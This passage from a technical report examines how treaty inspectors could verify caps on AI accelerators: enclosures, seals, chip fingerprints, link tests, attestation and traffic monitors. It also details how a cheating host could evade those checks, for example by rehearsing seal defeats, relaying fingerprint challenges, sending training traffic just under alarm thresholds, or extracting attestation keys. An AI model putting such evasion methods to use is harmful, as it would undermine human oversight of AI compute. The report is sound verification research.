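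*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch et al., 2023) extends the method to a whole room, with nuclear arms control as one intended use. The setup adds movable mirrors to the antennas in the room. While the inspector knows that the room is in order, the equipment records the radio response for many random mirror positions. Later the inspector asks for some of these positions again, and the host sends the new measurements. The setup could detect objects that had moved by centimetres, or by millimetres if they were close to the mirrors. A host might try to train a model that predicts the room's response, so the mirrors need far more possible positions than anyone could record.

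The paper lists data centres as a possible use for its method, but the method would be difficult to use in a room full of running servers, where technicians come and go, cables move, and failed accelerators need replacing. Each authorised change would require a new baseline. The method looks better suited to a locked store of spare accelerators, where nothing should move between visits.

### Choosing what to enclose

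According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. They expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy because they do not need to fit closely around a particular accelerator model.

Cooling is hardest when the enclosure covers only a single chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A cover must either fit between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat well, or enclose both and let the heat out. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid-cooled machines, they suggest circulating coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the boundary. They report no test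 of either idea.

Servicing is a bigger problem for enclosures that hold more accelerators. If each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, the host will have a reason to open about a third of eight-accelerator servers and nearly every 72-accelerator rack that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed. This would be expensive, because a rack of 72 would lose about 13 accelerators in four years at the same failure rate. Petrie and Aarne add that spares work better in racks where every accelerator connects to central switches than in networks such as Google's, where each chip passes data to its neighbours.

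| Enclosure | What it could protect | Main difficulty | Chance that an accelerator inside fails within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Fuses and wiring inside the package | Removing heat through or around the cover | 5% |
| Board | The above, plus the board's tracks and the identity of the package | A separate cover for each model of board | 5% |
| Server of 8 | The above, plus cables and added devices inside the server | Openings for air, power and network cables | 34% |
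| Rack of 72 | The above, plus the links between servers | Almost certain to need opening for repairs | 98% |

If the cap is in the network equipment, it may be best to enclose the whole pod. An enclosure around all 128 accelerators would need openings only for power, coolant and the capped network connection. Inspectors could then concentrate on one cable per pod and examine it at all 78 pods. A metal enclosure could also serve as the Faraday cage that Scher and Thiergart suggested for blocking hidden radios, and its closed interior would suit radio monitoring. But someone who got inside unnoticed would have access to every accelerator in the pod.

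A pod enclosure would do little to protect a cap set by fuses if a technician could alter an accelerator during an authorised repair. A cover on the package would protect the fuses during repairs to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne similarly recommend combining layers, because an outer enclosure makes it harder to reach the inner one with tools.

The strongest commercial enclosures protect small security processors that handle cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these products, although someone had broken an older IBM device. The makers disclose little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge its strength. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current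 enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

Work on accelerators themselves is at an early stage. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported mixed results in destroying an older Nvidia accelerator in response to tampering, and did not test a sensor to detect the tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing model weights eighth among the most important security projects. The module does not yet exist, and it would be meant to protect a model from thieves, whereas a capped accelerator has to be protected from its owner.

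### Is evidence of tampering enough?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a treaty should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software, which existing protections can address. Well-funded non-state groups can physically attack some chips. States can edit circuits or reverse-engineer whole chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups. Against states, it only has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find, as in IAEA safeguards.

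Similarly, Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can break older types of seal, but think it would be difficult to do so undetected on a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre. This argument is strong if the cap requires the host to unlock thousands of chips, but much weaker if 78 bridges would be enough.

Cankaya is more pessimistic about what tamper evidence can achieve. The host can practise in secret on a replica of the inspected system, and will use only the attacks that have proved reliable. Inspectors cannot know everything a rival state can do, so Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that tampering leaves a trace. Cankaya argues that seals and hardware fingerprints should never be the only defence, and wants cameras, sensors or even vetted guards to watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

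The disagreement is about whether attacks on different seals succeed or fail independently. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each defeated seal. If the host has defeated 78 seals and inspectors check them all, they have a 98 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Even with a 1 per cent chance per seal, they are more likely than not to notice one. Tamper evidence can therefore deter a state even though each seal is weak. But the calculation assumes independence, and a host that has practised until its method passes every time may get all 78 past the inspectors.

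If a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the host, it has to be at least 90 per cent sure that all 78 attacks will succeed, so each attack has to fail less than about once in 740 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident of such a low failure rate, the host would need about 2,200 rehearsals in a row without a failure. Rehearsing on ordinary seals, at 1.4 minutes and 62 cents each, would take one person 51 hours and cost about $1,400. If the enclosure is built into an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars and each rehearsal ruins the accelerator, the rehearsals would cost tens of millions. A state could afford that, but buying so many accelerators might attract attention.

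Cankaya's objection is right for seals, and Johnston's results already show what a practised attacker can do to them. Rehearsal is less useful against enclosures, because each one is expensive and has its own pattern. The host can practise the physical technique on other enclosures, but it has to preserve a pattern it has never worked on.

Rehearsal is also limited because the host can check its work only against the tests it knows about. Inspectors could exploit this by removing a few randomly chosen seals at each visit for laboratory examination, as the IAEA already does with its metal seals. They should not rely on keeping the laboratory's methods secret, since Johnston advises assuming that an adversary understands the security measures. Random selection would still prevent the host from reserving its best forgeries for the seals that went to the laboratory.

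The two positions are closer in practice than they appear. Ansari says the IAEA combines inspections with material accounting, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, so its model has never relied on seals alone. Cankaya expects inspectors to check seals at random, and notes that an attacker would have to get past every layer at the same time, on every attempt. Cankaya's design also protects different equipment, namely devices that record network traffic so that inspectors can later check the workloads. Guarding these devices is a smaller task than guarding 10,000 accelerators, but a host with classified machines would reject this arrangement.

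Cameras would help most with the slower part of an attack. The host can defeat a seal in a minute or two, but removing an accelerator and fitting an altered one takes longer, and a camera pointed at the rack doors could record it without showing a screen or a workload. However, the host would also have custody of the camera and could rehearse an attack on it. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, warn that seals and standard encryption do not adequately protect monitoring data, particularly against electronic and physical attacks. Cankaya suggests sensors that send inspectors only an alarm, which a classified site might accept more readily than continuous video.

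Guards are harder to deceive than seals, but their presence is also harder to negotiate. The host's own guards would give the other side no assurance, so the inspecting state would need its own people at the site, much as American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk. Even weak seals might help inspectors gain access. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) argues that easily negotiated measures with little security value can still get inspectors into a facility, where what they see and hear informally may be very useful. The danger is that governments start to treat an intact seal as proof that no tampering has occurred.

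How much continuous monitoring an agreement needs depends on the cap. If the cap is built into the silicon, package covers, seals and occasional visits may together be enough to deter the host. If a technician can lift the cap by moving a cable, a camera or guard needs to watch it all the time, because the host may have learned to replace the seal.

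## Identifying individual chips by their physical fingerprints

An intact seal or cover does not show which chip is underneath. To check that an accelerator still contains the chip they recorded, inspectors could measure the chip's physical fingerprint. In the most relevant published test, researchers identified 24 data-centre accelerators of one model almost without error. Nobody appears to have tried this on thousands of accelerators, over several years, or against a host imitating a chip it had removed.

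### Why chips of one design differ

A factory makes every chip of a model from the same design, but only to within a tolerance. A transistor may be slightly narrower or a wire slightly thicker than on the next chip, which changes how long a signal takes to get through. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on identifying processors, explains that a useful fingerprint must vary enough between devices to single one out, and must stay stable over time and in changing conditions.

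Makers add another difference when they disable parts of a chip. Nvidia's L40, a data-centre accelerator, has 144 processing units on the die but uses only 142, and the unused pair can differ from chip to chip. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each unit on two L40s took to fetch data from a cache, a fast memory that all the units share. The two cards' averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But matching units on the two cards typically differed by about 12 cycles, while repeated readings of one unit varied by less than a hundredth of a cycle.

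A classifier told the two cards apart every time. Alpay and Başaran think manufacturing variation and the pattern of disabled units were probably both responsible, but the cards also ran different drivers. They tested only two cards, so they could not measure how often two L40s would look alike.

### Enrolment, thresholds and errors

Inspectors would first enrol each chip by measuring it several times while they knew it was compliant and storing the results as its baseline. At a later visit, they would read the chip's serial number, measure the chip again and calculate the distance between the new measurement and the baseline stored for that number. Two measurements of the same chip are rarely identical, so inspectors would accept the chip if the distance was below a set threshold.

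A false match occurs when inspectors accept the wrong chip, and a false rejection occurs when they reject the right one. A stricter threshold for accepting a fingerprint match produces fewer false matches but more false rejections.

Suppose the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates are both one in 1,000. If inspectors checked all 10,000 accelerators in the hypothetical data centre, they would wrongly reject about ten genuine ones. A substitute picked at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of passing. These figures apply only if inspectors use each chip's serial number to select the one baseline to compare it with. If they compared a single chip with all 10,000 baselines, they would get about ten false matches.

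A host would look for substitutes that resemble declared chips. It could fingerprint 1,000 spare accelerators and compare each with the 10,000 declared ones, which gives 10 million pairs. With a false-match rate of one in 1,000, about 10,000 pairs would match, far more than the 78 substitutes the host needs. With a rate of one in a million, about ten would match. (This assumes that false matches come from a lasting resemblance between chips. If they come from noise, they will probably disappear at the next measurement.) Inspectors therefore need a much lower false-match rate than a test with random substitutes would suggest.

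### The H200 experiment

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wanted to check from a distance where an accelerator is. In their scheme, trusted servers at known places send it a challenge and time the reply, and the fingerprint confirms that the right chip has replied. The fingerprint comes from a race between the chip's processing units:

1. The server sends a random number, called a seed.
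2. In each round, the seed determines which thread (one strand of the program) takes part in each unit, and how long it waits.
3. After waiting, the threads compete to read a shared counter and add one to it.
4. The number that each thread reads records its place in the order.
5. The program repeats this for many rounds and joins the numbers into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

Small differences between chips affect the outcome of these races, so the order varies from chip to chip. Tee and Happel refined the program mainly by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips' internals for them to work out the best design. They built on a method for recognising devices through a web browser from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025).

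The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators from a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each accelerator with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of each set of ten runs for enrolment and the other two as later measurements, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers in the lists.

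The closest enrolled fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 per cent. The errors arose because a chip occasionally produced a fingerprint quite unlike its others. When Tee and Happel took the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent. They base their claim of "up to 100%" accuracy on this result.

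The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real inspection. The program always picked the closest of 24 enrolled chips, and the right one was always among them. A substitute from outside the group would also have had a closest match, so inspectors would need a similarity threshold to reject it. The paper does not give false-match or false-rejection rates for such a threshold. Taking the better of two runs also gives a substitute two chances to pass.

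The sample was also small. If one H200 in ten had an unreliable fingerprint, a group of 24 would still have an 8 per cent chance of containing none of them. Hohentanner and colleagues re-identified devices 70 per cent of the time in a larger pool of 500. Their program had to work inside a browser, so a program with direct access to the chip may do better. But a larger pool contains more chips that could be confused with one another, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip to keep the accuracy high.

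### Heat, age and new software

Tee and Happel left the effects of temperature, ageing, transport and power cycling to future work, and did not report testing driver changes. Experiments on other hardware give partial answers.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest range of tests, which identified the graphics processors in ordinary computers and phones by timing small drawing tasks in a web browser. Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference, but data-centre accelerators run hotter. Alpay and Başaran kept the L40 fully loaded for an hour, and its pattern of delays hardly changed even though it reached 63 °C. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also found that the pattern stayed almost the same under full load in a six-hour test of an RTX 5090, a gaming card.

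The finer details are less stable. Alpay and Başaran trained a program on readings from an idle L40 to recognise the card's individual processing units. The program was right only 8.5 per cent of the time when the card was busy, but 91.4 per cent after they retrained it on readings taken under load. Inspectors should therefore put every accelerator through the same warm-up before they measure it.

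Restarting is a more serious problem, because a host would probably want to restart a classified machine and clear its memory before inspectors ran anything on it. Laor and colleagues could identify a computer among ten identical ones 93 per cent of the time under steady conditions, but 50.3 per cent of the time after restarts. Some computers kept the same fingerprint, while others' fingerprints changed considerably with each restart. It is unclear whether a program with direct access to an H200 would have the same difficulty.

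Software updates also reduced accuracy. A program that Laor and colleagues trained on one version of the Chrome browser was right about 90 per cent of the time on that version and about 60 per cent on the next. Training on both versions restored the accuracy. A new accelerator driver could have a similar effect and make thousands of genuine chips fail the fingerprint check on the same day. A host might schedule an update so that it could blame the update when swapped chips failed. Inspectors could reduce this risk by bringing the driver they used at enrolment, though newer firmware might not work with it.

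There is little evidence on how ageing affects fingerprints. Laor and colleagues collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months, but did not separate the effect of age from those of restarts, updates and other programs. In one part of the experiment, they used ten earlier collections from each device and identified the right device 9.2 per cent of the time. That is far better than the 0.05 per cent expected from guessing, but far too unreliable to support an accusation of cheating. By contrast, Hohentanner and colleagues reported that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions in a test with over 2 million fingerprints.

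Data-centre accelerators may run at high temperatures for five years. Inspectors could track slow changes in a chip's fingerprint by updating the baseline after each successful match, but one false match would then make a substitute chip's fingerprint the new baseline.

### Imitating a fingerprint

A cheating host would have the original chip and could measure it as often as it liked before replacing it. If inspectors always used the same seed, the host could store the right answer and play it back. Tee and Happel avoid this by using a fresh, unpredictable seed each time. When they tested 16 seeds on eight accelerators, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

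Inspectors can only use seeds they have already tried on the chip, so they would have to try many when enrolling it. With eight runs per seed, 100 seeds would take about 39 minutes per accelerator, but a factory could enrol many accelerators at once. Tee and Happel propose enrolling chips before sale. If inspectors instead enrolled them on the host's machines, the host could record all the answers.

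The host could also keep the real 4417 in another room. When inspectors ran the program on the substitute, hidden software would forward the seed to the real chip and return its answer. Tee and Happel's timing check could expose a chip on another continent, but forwarding within one site would add less than a millisecond to a 2.9-second run. Inspectors would have to disconnect the server from the network during the measurement and make sure it had no hidden radio.

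Software that predicts a chip's answers would be harder to stop. Tee and Happel say their scheme is secure only if nobody can calculate the fingerprint in time without the chip, and that showing this would probably take several rounds of attack tests. Those tests do not appear to have begun. Laor and colleagues' *DRAWNAPART* (2026) describes a new version of the browser method that can detect a device that falsely reports which graphics processor it has, which is a different attack from copying one particular chip's timing pattern.

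Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a host could not be sure of defeating the next one. This would help only if inspectors had run each program at enrolment, since a program first run later would have no baseline for comparison. Inspectors would also have to keep the programs secret from the host, which would want to read any code before allowing it into a classified data centre.

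### Stored keys, built-in functions and surface images

Attestation with a secret key is the simplest way for a chip to prove its identity, and inspectors can check a signature with almost no risk of error. Alpay and Alpay point out that Nvidia's confidential computing system also signs measurements of the accelerator's firmware and configuration, which no timing fingerprint can do. But Tee and Happel warn that Nvidia did not design the system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. A laboratory might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser-scanning microscope.

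A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit, or a natural property of the chip, that responds to challenges differently on each chip. It is meant to avoid the need to store a key. In an arbiter PUF, the challenge selects two paths through the circuit, a signal is sent along both, and the output depends on which path is faster. Other PUFs use the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in memory cells at power-on. The chip can turn this pattern into a key at every start, much as the self-measuring cover does.

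Some PUFs can be cloned, despite their name. Researchers have trained software to predict arbiter PUFs' answers from a sample of them. In another case, a laboratory read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory and edited a second chip to reproduce it. A host that had kept the original accelerator would have plenty of time for either method. Designers can make PUFs harder to predict, but a purpose-built PUF has to be included in the chip's design before manufacture, so it can't be added to accelerators already in service. *CPU-Auth* describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated security component, but cheaper and easier to use on many devices.

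Inspectors could also photograph the accelerator. Under a microscope, the rough surface of a package, the edges of its printed markings and the shapes of solder joints on the board differ from one item to the next. An inspector would photograph a few small patches and compare later images with the originals, much as with the reflective tags developed for missiles. The method works without powering the accelerator or running software on the host's machine, and nobody can fool it by replaying a recorded response, because the inspector holds the camera.

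Cleaning off the thermal paste under the heat sink could scratch the surface. As with a tag, checking only the lid is a poor option, so inspectors would do better to photograph the joins between the lid, the package and the board. Before relying on this method, they would need to measure its error rates on accelerators that had been through years of heating and several repairs.

### What a match proves

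Laor and colleagues tested which component a timing fingerprint depends on by swapping parts between two identical computers. After they swapped the hard drives, their program still recognised each computer correctly. They then put the drives back and swapped only the processors, which contained the graphics units, and the fingerprints moved with the processors.

This is good evidence that the fingerprint comes from the silicon. It also means that a host could probably move a capped chip to a board with extra connections and still get a match. Alpay and Alpay say that their method does not prove firmware integrity. If a host got altered firmware past the signature check, for example with the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, the firmware would still be running on the original chip, so the fingerprint should match unless the new firmware changed the timing.

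Nobody appears to have published fingerprints of an accelerator before and after someone removed its cap, so the table gives the results expected from how each method works. The closest experimental evidence comes from the H200 test, for a replaced chip, and the exchange of processors, for a new board.

| Alteration | Timing fingerprint | Signed attestation | Surface images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another chip of the same model | Should not match, unless the host imitates the original | Fails, unless the host has extracted the key | Should not match, unless the host has reused the old lid |
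| Original package on a new board | Probably matches | Probably passes | Package matches; board does not |
| Firmware that lifts the cap | Probably matches | Should fail if the chip reports its firmware correctly | Match |
| Fuse edited in a laboratory | Unknown; may match if the edit affects only the links | Probably passes, unless it covers the fuse settings | May not match, because the laboratory had to open the package |
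| Added cable or radio in the server | Matches | Passes | Match, unless the addition is in the photographed area |

The edited fuse is the most important gap, because a fuse is one of the few caps that accelerators in service might already have. The published timing programs use the processing units, cache and memory, but the circuits for external links are elsewhere on the die, so restoring a link would probably not change the measurements. Removing and refitting the package might affect the power supply enough to change them, but inspectors could not distinguish this from an ordinary repair without testing both. A laboratory could settle much of the question by fingerprinting a few dozen accelerators, editing or reworking half of them, and measuring them all again.

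Another kind of fingerprint, which might reveal changes in software, comes from how computers round numbers as they calculate. Different combinations of hardware and software can round slightly differently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how a bug of ai hardware may become a feature for ai*, reports running AI models on dozens of set-ups. Results were nearly always identical when the settings stayed the same, and changes in the set-up produced consistent differences. This method identifies a type of set-up, so it probably couldn't distinguish two H200s running the same software. It would also miss firmware that restored a link without affecting the arithmetic.

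### What the measurement could reveal

A program can fingerprint an accelerator without access to what it has been computing. The program that Alpay and Başaran used has no special privileges, times only its own requests for data and extracts no secret information. Their results suggest one small leak, since the fine detail of the measurements differs between an idle card and a busy one. A measurement taken without an agreed warm-up might show whether the accelerator had just been working hard. The leak could be larger if other programs were running at the same time. Alpay and Alpay note that programs sharing an accelerator disturb one another's timing and that researchers have used this to pass hidden messages. The host should stop all other work and wipe the memory before the measurement.

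The inspectors' program could also do more than they claimed. It might search for leftover data and hide what it found in the small variations of a fingerprint, where nobody could easily tell it from noise. Tee and Happel have published their code, so a host could read it and build the program itself. Publishing the code protects the host, but it also makes the method easier to study and imitate. As a compromise, inspectors could reveal a program they had kept in reserve on the day of the visit, and give the host a few hours to examine it before running it on a disconnected server.

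The stored baselines may be more sensitive than the measurement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, points out that software updates cannot remove the manufacturing differences behind a hardware fingerprint, so a host could not change a chip's fingerprint as it would a password. If an intelligence service had the baselines and managed to run an ordinary program on one of the accelerators, it could recognise the chip and learn that the program had reached a particular classified site. It could also recognise accelerators that the host later sold or moved to a commercial data centre. The host would have good reason to insist that the baselines stay at the site, in a container that neither side could open alone.

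## Testing the cap by running the hardware

A chip's fingerprint may still match after the host has restored a disabled link, so inspectors also need to test the cap itself. They could run a harmless program of their own on the accelerator, after the host has stopped its work and cleared the memory, and measure how fast the links carry data. A speed above the cap would prove a violation, but a speed within it is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the host can make an uncapped accelerator run slowly during the test.

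Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which passed official emissions tests for years. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the cars' software recognised the tests and ran the full pollution controls only then.

### Bringing up the links and timing them

Nobody appears to have published a link test for a capped accelerator, but the general procedure follows from how links work. A link needs a working circuit at each end, and the two ends must exchange signals to set a speed before any data can pass. Inspectors would connect the accelerator to a device whose links all work, use the driver to try to start every link, including the disabled ones, and record which respond. They would then measure how fast random data moves through each working link and through all of them together. Random data cannot be compressed, so compression would not inflate the measured speed. They would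 also have to time the slower routes through the server's processor and network card.

A short test can give the wrong result if the cap allows bursts. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes capping traffic between pods at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, averaged over 60 seconds. A pod could send its whole allowance for the minute, 7.5 gigabytes, in 0.15 seconds over a 400-gigabit link and still comply. Inspectors who measured for one second might report a violation, so the test should last for several averaging periods.

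If a disabled link stays down, inspectors learn that it did not start with the firmware, driver and commands they used, but not whether a fuse or the firmware stopped it. The maker could prepare test firmware that ignores software limits and tries to use every link. Links disabled by fuses should still stay down, while links limited only by firmware would start at once. However, a host could use the same test firmware to remove a firmware cap. The maker should therefore supply it only for caps built into the hardware, and sign it only for the accelerators being tested.

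Inspectors would get a better result by testing without the host's server. They could move a few randomly chosen accelerators to a test machine that both sides had built and examined, and connect them to a partner accelerator of their own. The host's drivers could then no longer slow the links. But the test would miss a host that lifts the cap by disturbing the chip at start-up, because the host would not do this on the test machine.

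An edited chip could also keep a restored link switched off until it received a secret command. If the command were 64 bits long, trying every possibility at a million a second would take more than half a million years. Inspectors therefore cannot rule out a hidden link by testing for longer. Alpay and Alpay describe a similar asymmetry in checking a machine's location from the delay in its replies, since a host can add delay but cannot remove it.

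### What a latency map can show

Alpay and Alpay developed their timing program for customers who rent an accelerator and want to check they received the right one. The program uses one processing unit at a time to read from different parts of the accelerator's memory. Each read depends on the one before, so the reads cannot overlap and the program can time them accurately. It records the delays in a latency map, a table with a row for each processing unit and a column for each part of the memory. A "topology certificate" combines a summary of the map with cryptographic digests of the program and its settings, so someone else can check the result without a GPU.

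Running the program on five rented Nvidia accelerators produced maps that showed differences in their design. The H200's 132 processing units fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's half of the memory took about 31 clock cycles longer. The B200 has two dies in one package, and its 148 units split into two groups of 74, with delays of about 278 cycles within a die and 308 between dies. The older V100 showed no split. In the six-hour RTX 5090 test, a unit's delay typically varied by only 0.09 cycles, so a difference of 30 cycles is easy to detect. Inspectors could use the method to detect an accelerator that isn't the model on its label.

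The test of whether the maps could identify individual accelerators was less demanding, because it used only two cards, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products with different numbers of processing units and amounts of cache. A classifier assigned the 358 units to the right card with 100 per cent accuracy, but this is little evidence that one H200 could not pass for another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that such timings can separate two cards of the same model.

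A latency map could show that a host had switched disabled processing units back on. The H200's die has 144 units, of which Nvidia enables 132, so a map with 133 rows would prove alteration. A map with 132 rows could still miss a restored unit, because altered firmware could hide it from the inspectors' program. Nvidia's ordinary software can already divide an accelerator so that a program has access to only some of its units. The map also would not show whether a fuse or the firmware was keeping a missing unit off. It would be most useful for checking a cap on computing speed, as a quick search for units that should be disabled.

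The map is of little use in its present form for checking a cap on the interconnect, because the delays arise inside one package and the test does not use the circuits that connect it to other accelerators. But the B200 result does show the effect of a link between two dies. Inspectors might be able to extend the method by timing reads from a neighbouring accelerator's memory, which should be much quicker if a direct link is working. Nobody appears to have tried this as a check on a cap, and it would still miss a link that the host had switched off for the visit.

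### Comparing the firmware with an approved version

An inspector can connect a reader to the memory chip that holds the firmware and compare its contents with the approved version. A match shows only that the chip holds the approved version at that moment. The host may have restored it just before the inspection, or the accelerator may load its firmware from somewhere else. Requesting a copy through the running accelerator is less reliable, because altered firmware can return a stored copy of the approved version.

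Attestation improves on this because the hardware measures the firmware before running it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a distant party can trace back to the manufacturer. For an accelerator, the check would work roughly as follows:

1. Code built permanently into the chip runs first and calculates a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
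2. The chip records the digest and some of its settings, then starts the firmware.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, so that the host cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number, the digest and the settings with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the digest with that of the approved firmware.

Nvidia's H100 can already attest to its start-up code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential computing mode, according to *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on proving properties of AI models.

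If the signature is valid and the digest is right, the inspector has good evidence that the chip started with the approved firmware. The host might still have taken control later through a flaw in that firmware. A valid signature would also give no evidence about a fuse cap unless the signed settings included the link fuses.

The inspector also has to trust the maker, which issues the keys and certificates. If the maker is in the host's country, the host's government might be able to get a valid signature on a false statement. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with on-chip verification. They call for open-source designs for secure start-up and confidential computing that outsiders have examined thoroughly, and note that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

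### Attestation when the host holds the machine

Cloud companies combine attestation with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. On Nvidia's systems, a customer checks a signed statement from the server's processor and another from the accelerator.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on this arrangement that requires physical access to the machine. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, and used the data it recorded to extract the keys Intel processors use to sign their statements. On AMD processors, the attack exposed different keys, which are used inside the protected area. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack worked on fully updated processors. A host with an Intel signing key could sign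 a false description of its machine. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use these keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without the protection the customer believes is in place.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because its technology was not designed to cover physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the attack, Intel repeated its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. *PAL\*M* makes the same assumption and also excludes the physical swapping of accelerators. This is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard the building, but not for a treaty inspector, because the owner of the building is the suspect.

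*TEE.fail* does not make every accelerator's signature worthless, because the published accounts describe keys taken from server processors, not accelerators. An inspector who connected an accelerator to a trusted test machine and queried it directly would not depend on the host's processor. But the accelerator's own key would still have to withstand attack by a state laboratory, and Tee and Happel doubted that Nvidia had designed it to do so.

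Keeping people away from the hardware would not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors using software alone. This attack would have left an enclosure around the server intact. Inspectors should investigate whenever attestation fails, but give only modest weight to a valid signature from a machine that the host has held for years.

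### Measuring traffic while the host works

Continuous measurement would make it harder for a host to behave well only during tests. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for the data passing through its NVLink and PCI Express connections. But firmware can access these counters, and Nvidia designed them for debugging, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed on-chip meters against a hostile owner.

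In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured network traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the data that passed between them and reported every 15 seconds. Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for network limits, supervised the project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

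| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | Mostly none, with bursts of about 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Text inference | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | Less than image generation |

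A limit of 1 megabyte per second would have separated the training from the inference, although loading a model briefly exceeded it, as Scher and Thiergart had expected. The results also ease the concern that a cap would rule out images and video, but the image test involved only one request every two seconds. Even at this low rate, traffic peaked at more than five times the 125 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart proposed for a whole pod, so their cap would have delayed some images.

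The limit also has to grow with the pod. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, the text model fitted on a single server, so only requests and answers crossed the link. Large models spread their inference over dozens of accelerators that need fast connections with one another, so the limit would have to apply to data entering and leaving the whole group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 accelerators running a very large text model at full speed would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, more than the limit in their experiment.

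Sarbakysh and Moskvin imitated a cheating host by training with a method called DiLoCo, with the servers pooling their results only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each burst of traffic was at least 150 times the limit.

The monitor had a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, an average of about 0.56 megabytes per second. A more careful host could have stayed below both thresholds by sending its data at a steady 0.5 megabytes per second instead of in bursts, and it would have moved the same 100 gigabytes in about 56 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their attempt at evasion was naive, and they point out that a host could also fit bursts between the 15-second readings until the hourly alarm went off. A device that enforces the limit would avoid this timing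 problem, because it holds back excess data whether or not anyone is taking a reading.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their software-only version as "trivially spoofable". The host owns the servers that run the monitor, so it can change the monitor's reports, which they think an average developer could do with little effort. The monitor also watched only the main Ethernet port and the PCI Express connections, so it would have missed data sent through another port or the management network. The prototype is good evidence that training and inference look very different on a small system, but it does not test whether a hostile host could hide the difference.

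A limiter in separate hardware is out of reach of the server's ordinary software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built such a prototype in 2026. It uses a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory, to limit each server tray's traffic. No attack test of the prototype appears to be public. A host could try to load different firmware onto the card, replace the card or run a cable around it.

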